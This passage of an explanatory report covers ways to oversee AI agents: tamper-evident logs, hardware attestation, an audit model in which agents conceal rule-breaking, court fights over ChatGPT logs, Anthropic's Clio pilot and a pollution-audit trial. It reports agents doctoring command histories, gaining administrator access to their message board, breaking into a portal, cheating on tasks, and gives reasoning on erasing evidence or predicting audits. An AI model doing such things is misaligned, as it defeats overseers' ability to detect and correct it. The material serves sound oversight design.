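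A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Suppose a log has eight records. Its operator hashes each record to get h1 to h8, then joins each neighbouring pair and hashes the result to get h12, h34, h56 and h78. Repeating the step gives h1234 and h5678, and repeating it again gives a single hash called the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone who has record 3 can do the rest:

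| Start with | Add from the proof | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record 3 | Nothing | h3 |
| h3 | h4 | h34 |
| h34 | h12 | h1234 |
| h1234 | h5678 | The root |

If the result matches the published root, record 3 is in the log. An altered record would give a different root.

A log of eight records needs three hashes in its proof because eight is 2³, and each doubling of the log adds only one more. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion records needs about 30 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the whole proof is under a kilobyte.

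### Proving that a log has only grown

An operator also has to show that it has not changed old entries when adding new ones. Suppose an outsider saved the root when the log had six records, so that root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight records, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78.

The outsider first combines h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the old root. They then hash h56 and h78 to get h5678, combine it with h1234, and check the result against the new root. If both match, the first six records are the same as before. This check, called a consistency proof, is also short for very large logs, and the outsider does not need to see any of the records.

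Neither proof can detect an operator that keeps two versions of the log. Such an operator could show Iranian users a version with a false Google certificate and show Google a version without it. Each version would have its own root and valid proofs. To expose the deception, people who have seen different versions must compare their roots, or independent witnesses must sign one root that everyone else checks.

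*Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a newer design from the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), builds such witnesses into the certificate. Each authority would keep a log of everything it issues, and other organisations would check the log and add their signatures. This is closer to what an AI company might accept, because the company could run its own log while others also vouched for it.

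### Logging agents' actions without publishing them

Website certificates are public documents, but agents' transcripts can contain private emails and card numbers. The company would therefore keep the transcripts and send only hashes to outside logs.

A plain hash can still reveal a short or predictable record. If a record contains only a payment between €0.01 and €10,000, anyone could hash all million possible amounts within seconds and see which one matches. Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashing does not keep such guessable fields confidential. The usual solution is a salt, a long random number that the company adds to the record before hashing it. The company stores the salt with the transcript and gives it only to people who may read that record.

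Even salted hashes reveal when an agent was active. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out that registering a record discloses that an interaction took place, and that shared identifiers can reveal the size and shape of a task. Publishing one root hash for a large batch of records discloses less.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working version. It records what the agent proposed to do, which rules the software applied, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator would therefore lack the best evidence of the agent's intentions.

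The software groups records into batches, typically of 100, and writes each batch's chained root to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. An auditor who needs three records out of a thousand can be given the decryption keys for only those three. But anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, could read every record in it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone did not detect when the last record was edited or deleted, because no later record contained its hash. With Merkle trees added, the system caught every change, but only the outside copy of the trees' roots exposed a second version of the log. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test is better evidence that the software works than that companies would use it honestly.

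Speed, storage and cost are not serious obstacles. The software added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action, and publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. If OpenAI's internal coding agents made two billion tool calls in five months, as in the earlier estimate based on 100 calls per run, publishing the roots would cost about $46,000 and the log would take up about a terabyte. A blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. A company and its regulator could agree on a few log operators instead, which may be simpler and cheaper.

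Saving records reliably takes more time than hashing them. If software lets an agent proceed before a record is safely on disk, a crash can erase the record. In Beshane's test on one computer, waiting for the disk each time reduced capacity from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240, and raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that spends several seconds on each step, but a large company would need to spread the work over several machines.

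*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool with a hash-chained log that the vendor runs. The vendor can edit the log, but a customer who kept an earlier hash can tell, so Zorz's statement that the vendor "cannot edit" it is inexact. *Right to History* (2026) applies transparency logs to agents' actions at the operating-system level.

With outside logs, an investigator could choose entry numbers at random and demand the matching records. If the company had deleted a transcript, the hash could not restore it, but the company could not deny that the record had existed. METR's team was able to test OpenAI's transcripts in a similar way only because the agents' message board had survived as a separate record.

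### Missing and false entries

If a transcript matches its logged hash, nobody has changed it since it was logged, but the company may have left other transcripts out of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their software cannot guarantee completeness because it does not capture actions that bypass it.

Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because browsers reject unlogged certificates, so certificates from an issuer that skips the logs are of little use to websites. Most of an agent's actions face no such check, so a server, for example, will delete a file whether or not anyone has logged the command.

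Logged records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider whose software read at most 8,388,608 bytes of a web page before hashing it. For 74 addresses, it stopped at exactly that limit. The hashes were correct, but they covered only the part the software had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. Such a statement would be useful to an honest company, but a dishonest one could falsify it.

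Finally, an entry may have been false from the start. A log would preserve a doctored command history like those some agents produced in the Hugging Face attack, just as a tachograph will sign a false reading from a rigged sensor. If an intruder takes over the computer that does the recording, nobody can trust the entries it makes afterwards, but the hashes already held elsewhere still protect the older ones.

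### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gives outsiders evidence about which program made a record. Some processors contain a secret key and can run software in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot easily read or alter. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with the key. An outsider checks the signature, then compares the hash with the hash of a recording program that experts have already inspected. If someone has changed the code, for example to stop it logging payments, the two hashes will differ.

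To use this for agents, a company would route every tool call through a small program in the protected area, which would log the call before passing it on. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this as future work. The outsider would no longer have to trust the company that the logging program was switched on. They would still have to trust the chip maker and check that the agent had no other route to the internet, because the program would not log calls sent that way.

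Companies can already run AI models on such hardware. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a live evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on a protected processor and graphics chip. The test was meant to be double-blind, so that the evaluators would not get the model and Google would not see the questions. MINT Lab stresses that the hardware's encryption is not enough, because it was designed to protect one user from an untrustworthy cloud provider, and here each party had something to hide from the other. Monitoring has the same problem when a company wants to protect its model and an outsider wants to keep the monitoring rules secret.

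### Records from the other side of an action

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of a task under a shared identifier. In the hotel booking example, the traveller would keep a record of the instruction, in addition to the records kept by the deployer and the hotel.

The traveller's record matters because a hotel cannot normally see what the traveller asked for. Fortune (2026) describes an agent told to search but not buy. If the agent still has a valid login token that permits purchases, a retailer will complete the sale, because the restriction exists only in the AI company's systems. The agent would have to carry a signed copy of the instruction for the retailer to check before completing the sale.

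Banks and retailers could also require a receipt from an outside log before accepting an agent's payment, much as browsers require proof that a certificate was logged. The log would then cover nearly all agent payments, except those by agents that don't identify themselves. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design also fails if the outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

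### When more audits lead to better hiding

Agents that expect an audit may behave better, but they may also hide more. Gans and Holden (2026) model this choice mathematically in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* An agent can either do a task as authorised or break the rules and decide how much effort to put into concealing it. The developer sets the chance of an audit and the penalty, which is a deduction from the score that training teaches the agent to maximise.

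The expected penalty is the chance of an audit, times the chance that the evidence survives, times the penalty. An agent breaks the rules if its gain, minus the cost of hiding the violation, is greater than the expected penalty.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The penalty is 100 points. An agent can spend 3 points on hiding, which reduces the chance that the evidence survives from 100% to 20%. In 1,000 runs the agent could gain 4 points by breaking the rules, and in another 1,000 it could gain 12.

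With a 2% chance of an audit, the expected penalty is 2 points without hiding and 0.4 with it. Hiding would lower it by 1.6 points but lose the agent 3, so agents break the rules openly in all 2,000 runs. Audits catch them in about 40 runs.

With an 8% chance, the expected penalty is 8 points without hiding and 1.6 with it, so hiding is now worthwhile. An agent that could gain 4 points would have 1 left after hiding, less than the expected penalty of 1.6, so it obeys. An agent that could gain 12 would have 9 left, so it breaks the rules. Audits catch about 16 of these 1,000 violations. Four times as many audits have halved the number of violations, but the share caught has fallen from 2% to 1.6%. A developer that counted only the cases it caught would think violations had fallen by 60%.

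The next table shows what it would take to deter the agents that could gain 12 points.

| Chance of audit | Evidence survives | Penalty | Expected penalty | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100 | 2 | Breaks the rules openly |
| 8% | 20% | 100 | 1.6 | Breaks the rules and hides it |
| 8% | 20% | 1,000 | 16 | Obeys |
| 1% | 20% | 10,000 | 20 | Obeys |
| Any | 0% | Any | 0 | Breaks the rules and hides it |

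Rare audits can therefore work if the penalty is large enough, but no penalty works if the agent can easily erase all the evidence. This is the strongest argument for keeping hashes and backup copies where agents cannot reach them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which a credible audit gives agents more reason to attack any evidence they can reach.

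The agent also must not know in advance whether it will be audited. Suppose it could give up 3 points to find out, then gain 12 points by breaking the rules only when no audit was coming. It would come out ahead on average if the chance of an audit were below 75%, however large the penalty. Developers should therefore choose which runs to audit after the agent has acted.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, notes that these results are theoretical predictions, not measurements of real agents. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a formal penalty may not change what an agent prefers, and that it may lose nothing by hiding when it uses the developer's computers. Audits also need people to follow up on them. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find that adding AI detection can produce a backlog instead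 of deterrence when human reviewers are scarce.

Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation in the Hugging Face attack survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. They blame the penalty and the timing of the check. Many of the tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. An agent earned nothing if it stopped and would also have earned nothing if it was disqualified for cheating, so it had no reason not to try cheating. A tamper-evident log would not have changed that, but giving agents some credit for stopping and reporting that a task was impossible might have.

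## ChatGPT logs in court and research without raw conversations

Outsiders can check a transcript against a logged hash only if somebody has kept the transcript. But a large store of conversations also attracts people with other uses for it. In copyright suits against OpenAI, US judges made the company keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, then made it give publishers millions of conversations from people who weren't involved in the dispute. Anthropic has tried letting outside researchers study conversations without reading them.

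### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which contain users' prompts and the model's answers, to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI normally kept deleted chats for about 30 days.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had chosen deletion and that many privacy laws gave them the right to it. By May the company still had not said whether it would keep these chats without a court order, and the publishers had presented figures suggesting that there were many. In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs it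 would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the litigation, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A few users may have done so, but the order also covered everyone who had deleted a question about an illness or a divorce.

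The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers named. A chat that a user in Chicago deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore still exist.

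### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed 20 million, at most about 0.1% of the tens of billions it stored. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 instead required OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

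OpenAI appealed to Stein, stressing the privacy of users who were not parties to the case (OpenAI, 2025). In its updated appeal in December, it argued that Wang had given those users' interests too little weight. It also disputed the relevance of most of the sample. The publishers had cited research that classified 14–24% of ChatGPT conversations as seeking information. In its letter of 14 November, OpenAI replied that asking how to poach an egg has nothing to do with newspapers, and that even on the publishers' figures up to 86% of the logs were irrelevant. The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, said the privacy concern was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

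Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the privacy objection and the proposed search. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein found that case different because wiretaps record people secretly, whereas ChatGPT users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI.

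The publishers had a good reason to want conversations that did not mention them. If OpenAI handed over 500 chats containing copied articles, nobody could tell whether they came from a thousand chats or 20 million. A company's own search can also miss relevant records, as METR's team found when OpenAI selected transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. But measuring something common did not require a sample of 20 million chats. If 1% of chats reproduced an article, a random sample of 100,000 would measure that share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The larger sample is useful mainly for finding rare events. If one chat in a million reproduced an article, it would contain about 20 such chats, while the smaller sample would probably contain none.

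OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand for each affected conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it masked personal information and set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant.

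On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers another 88 million anonymous conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that they dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text.

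In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI said for two years that it couldn't search its logs for their articles, although it had the tools and had already collected a searchable set of 78 million anonymised chats. They also say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting them after Wang's order. They say it had to replace about a tenth of the 20 million chats they had selected, which they believe made the sample less representative. OpenAI denies obstructing them. In its reply, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), it said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence.

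The main copyright question remains undecided. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

The publishers had legal powers that METR lacked. They questioned an OpenAI engineer under oath, and when the engineer came poorly prepared, Wang ordered a second session. The publishers say they learned about the search tools in that session. But they obtained this access to protect their copyrights, and the users whose chats they received had no lawyer of their own in the dispute. OpenAI argued for those users' privacy, though it also had a financial reason to keep the chats out of court.

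### What an agent's record adds

A chat mostly contains what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. An agent's transcript can also contain everything its tools returned. When the agent in the hotel example searches the traveller's inbox for the conference dates, it may find an email from a colleague who cannot attend because of an operation. The software copies that email into the transcript, though the traveller never typed it and the colleague may not know the agent exists. An agent with access to files or a bank account could copy a client's contract or a year of payments into its transcript.

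Stein's point about voluntary messages is therefore much weaker for agents, because the colleague only emailed a friend and, unlike the traveller, did not choose to use an agent.

Removing names also protects people less. Suppose the record shows that somebody flew from Oslo to a conference with 300 participants and left a day early. If the organisers publish a list of participants, a few minutes of searching might identify the traveller. The company could also remove the city, dates and conference, but then an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had booked the right flight.

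A deployer can avoid some of this by recording less. Its software could log when the agent opened an email and a hash of the text, but leave the text itself in the mailbox. Investigators who needed the email could ask the traveller for it. However, if an email contained hidden instructions that misled the agent, and the sender or the agent later deleted it, the best evidence would be gone.

### Who could reach an independent store

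An independent body that held agents' transcripts would face the same demands as OpenAI. US courts can order organisations that are not part of a lawsuit to produce records, so the publishers could have subpoenaed a non-profit archive that held the logs.

Criminal investigators can also take a record made for safety, as the FBI did with the cockpit voice recorder from United Airlines Flight 93. Intelligence agencies may demand records in bulk and in secret. A court order required Verizon to give the US National Security Agency (NSA) its customers' call records every day, and the public learned of the order only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked it in 2013.

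Someone could steal agents' records rather than get them through a court order, and the thief could be another agent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the system that stored their message board. An independent store would have to keep out the monitored agents as well as human hackers.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Researchers can answer some questions about AI use without reading anyone's messages. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works.

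The tool samples conversations, and Anthropic's model Claude answers the same questions about each one. A researcher might ask "What task is the user working on?" or "Does the assistant disagree with the user?" For the hotel booking, Claude might answer the first question with "arranging travel to a work event", leaving out the traveller's name and the city. Ordinary software can answer simpler questions, such as how many messages the user sent.

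The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called *k*-means then sorts the answers into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Claude then gives each cluster a short description and a name, such as "Planning business travel".

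Finally, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, or merges it with others. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts. These hide individual records, as the masked totals of smart meters do, but Clio can summarise text as well as add up numbers.

A minimum size does not hide every small count. Suppose the tool reports that, in a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium, but withholds the figure for high frustration because it is too small. Anyone can work out that exactly one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a breach of privacy only if it helps somebody learn about an identifiable person or organisation.

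### The research pilot of 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which three outside groups used the tool: a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR. Anthropic says it believes the groups produced the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

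The outside groups chose their research questions and designed the studies. Anthropic helped them phrase questions the tool could handle, and its lawyers and privacy staff approved the final versions. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the summaries with the originals. Anthropic then ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May, excluding those of business customers, and paid for the runs. The groups never saw any raw conversations from Claude's users.

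Anthropic's contracts let it review results for user privacy, confidential company information, material that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. Its staff read every cluster description and had the final say on what to share.

| Group | Records | Clusters edited or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai chats | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai chats | 3.33% | 3.85% |
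| METR | Sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic removed all of that question's results because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic gave the groups a reason for each cluster it changed or removed. It says it shared most evidence of misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Those descriptions could help others do the same, though they would also interest anyone judging how well the safeguards work.

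According to Anthropic's summary, the Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in more than half of conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed, though this doesn't show which caused which.

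METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The results depend on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI. METR found that such guesses correlated with known times from an earlier study. This suggests that the guesses rank tasks reasonably well by length, but guesses that were all twice the true time would correlate just as well and would greatly exaggerate the time saved.

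Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to attack the results. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. The test is good evidence that a moderately well-funded outsider would struggle to identify people from the published summaries, but it did not cover the security of the raw conversations on Anthropic's servers.

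### What the summaries can miss

The minimum cluster size protects unusual users by hiding unusual events. A random sample would probably miss a single bad run, such as the one in which an agent broke into the Medicare portal. Even if the sample included that run, the tool would drop it or merge it into a larger cluster.

A bigger incident could also be missed, because each cluster needs a minimum number of accounts. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If one customer had launched them all from a single account, a cluster describing the attack would have fallen below that minimum. A monitor looking for incidents would have to change the rule for company accounts, which would make it easier to identify the companies.

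The tool can also exaggerate problems. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and has no option to answer "nothing", it will find fault in all of them. Its instructions also favour descriptions that clearly state harmful behaviour, so a correct answer given without caveats can end up under "overconfidence". When Anthropic checked the original tool by hand, clusters clearly described all but about 3% of their conversations. But that test covered the topics of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings, on which much of the new research depends. Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is.

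Outsiders can't easily find these mistakes. They can check the tool's work on WildChat, but WildChat conversations are more casual than typical Claude use, and some questions that worked on them produced misleading results on Anthropic's data. An outside group could write several thousand realistic agent transcripts with known faults and have Anthropic run them through the tool. This would show which faults the tool misses and whether it reports faults that aren't there, but not whether Anthropic had chosen its real sample fairly. The test also wouldn't change the fact that Claude is judging Claude's conversations.

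The researchers gained one kind of independence that METR's team lacked at OpenAI, where the company had agreed to the questions and set the scope. METR's study also overlapped with Anthropic's own analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, so an outside group can now compare its conclusions with the company's on similar data. But if the two disagree, neither METR nor its readers can read the conversations to check who is right.

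In agent monitoring, summaries, like totals, are therefore most useful for deciding which transcripts to request. The pilot's terms did not let the outside groups request any transcripts, although Anthropic passed clusters that showed misuse to its own safety team.

### A second copy or a separate key

If a company gives an independent body a copy of its transcripts and keeps the original, thieves have two places to attack. If each store had a 2% yearly chance of a serious breach, and the risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 4%. The company could delete its copy after the transfer, but it needs recent transcripts to monitor its agents and fix faults. An independent body that served several companies would also hold all their users' records in one place. Critics raised the same objection to the database of investors' trades.

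The US government faced a similar choice over telephone records. After the Verizon order leaked, President Barack Obama considered moving the NSA's collection to a private third party. In January 2014, he warned that this could cost more, create legal uncertainty and reduce accountability. In 2015, Congress left the records with the telephone companies and required the NSA to request those connected to specific search terms, normally with a court's approval.

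Splitting control of the records would protect them better than copying them. For example, after 30 days the company could encrypt its transcripts and erase its copy of the key, leaving the independent body with the only one. A thief would then have to break into both organisations, which at the same odds would happen in about 0.04% of years. Neither organisation could read old transcripts without the other. But either could destroy the evidence by losing its half, so the independent body would need a backup of the key and a second party would need to hold a copy of the encrypted files.

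Encryption would not stop a court, which could order both organisations to cooperate. A small non-profit might also give in sooner than OpenAI, which could afford years of litigation. The better protections against legal demands are to record less, delete what investigators no longer need, and restrict by law what others may do with the rest, as governments do with cockpit recordings.

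## Who pays the auditor, tested on polluting factories in Gujarat

An outside body can keep its records safe from thieves and courts and still be subject to regulatory capture, which means it serves the companies it is supposed to watch. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how capture happens and how common it is. Most of the evidence comes from case histories, but four economists ran a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors, then measured whether the auditors told the truth.

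### Stigler's theory of regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. People now associate him with the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase.

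An industry often gains more by asking the state to keep out competitors than by asking for money, because new firms would claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler's examples include the US airline regulator of the time, which had not allowed in a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such favours because each of them loses little. Limits on oil imports cost Americans about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each, which was hardly worth anyone's time to fight. The oil companies had far more at stake, and they could offer politicians votes and campaign money in return.

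Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and the limits tended to be stricter in states where the average rail journey was short. But the limits were also looser where roads were better, as they would have been if states had cared only about their roads.

Rules that protect the public can also favour large companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, drug testing and the American banking reforms of 2010. Big firms can afford both more easily than small ones. Expensive monitoring rules for AI agents could likewise make agents safer and benefit the largest developers.

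Stigler thought it was pointless to lecture regulators about their duty. He argued that reformers who wanted regulators to behave differently would have to reward them for something other than serving the industry. The Gujarat trial similarly changed how auditors were rewarded.

### Shared outlook and dependence on information

Regulators can also favour an industry because they have come to agree with it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that this helps explain why American regulators loosened so many banking rules before 2008. According to a summary of his argument in ProMarket, an economics publication, regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status and people they know socially.

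An agency may also rely on company information that it lacks the staff to question, or companies may overwhelm it with complicated submissions. Outside monitors of AI agents are especially exposed to this, as METR's team was at OpenAI.

Money can influence a public body too. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator, collected fees from the institutions it supervised, and Kwak says it appeared to attract them by promising lax regulation. It let one bank, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look healthier than it was. But he concedes that there were plausible arguments at the time for much of the era's deregulation, so it is hard to prove that regulators knowingly acted against the public interest.

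### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture too readily. Every regulation benefits somebody, so a critic who looks for a winner will find one. They want the critic to define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it.

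A 1927 dispute illustrates the last requirement. The US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers assumed that established stations had quietly arranged this to keep out rivals. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that there is no evidence of such pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

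Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a rule produces benefits worth 100 and costs 40, a net gain of 60. If industry influence reduces that gain by 20, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the rule. A reduction of 70 would be strong capture, because the public would then be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and they think companies now more often try to weaken regulation than to use it against competitors.

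Some scholars would accept less proof. The law professor Sidney Shapiro, quoted in The Regulatory Review, says an agency that frequently favours the companies it regulates raises "at least an inference of capture". Proof of intent is a reasonable requirement before abolishing an agency or accusing its staff, but someone designing a new monitor does not need it, because they can remove a conflict of interest in advance without accusing anyone.

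### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the firm.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

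Auditors had little to fear from filing a false report, even though the system had safeguards. The board could strike off auditors who did so, and it had to recertify each audit team every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the board considered the audits too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

### The trial

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and kept 240 in the old one for comparison.

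In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat. If an auditor invented the results of ten visits, the engineers had about an 89% chance of checking at least one.

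In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under each system.

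| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers' repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the factory had not hired them. This makes it unlikely that the reformed system simply attracted more honest firms.

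The false figures tended to fall just under the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of auditors' readings in the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The auditors' figures therefore can't be explained by factories cleaning up just enough to comply, or by industry having persuaded the state to set a limit it could easily meet.

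About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the measurable improvement was in water pollution. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.40, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings count for less.

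The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's power, compared with under 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. Better information seems to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the board to act on it.

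Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. The estimate omits some of what factories spent on reducing pollution.

### Four changes at once

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and some would probably not work alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody rechecked them, and factories that chose their own auditors could keep hiring ones known to be lenient.

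The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped when accuracy pay began, while reports in the old system stayed flat. Something else could have changed in the reformed system at the same time, but the timing is consistent with an effect of accuracy pay. In the old system, audit firms reported more accurately after the engineers had recently checked one of their clients, which suggests that repeat checks also had their own effect.

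The study paid for the central fund, so the trial did not test a levy on factories, which might have lobbied to keep the levy small. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could fade if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### More inspections by the state

At the same time, the researchers tested whether more inspections by the pollution board itself would help. They doubled the inspection rate for some factories and had the board choose the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

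When the board chose which factories to inspect, it might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest, while half of all factories got less than one. Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further, because the board still had poor information about which factories were polluting.

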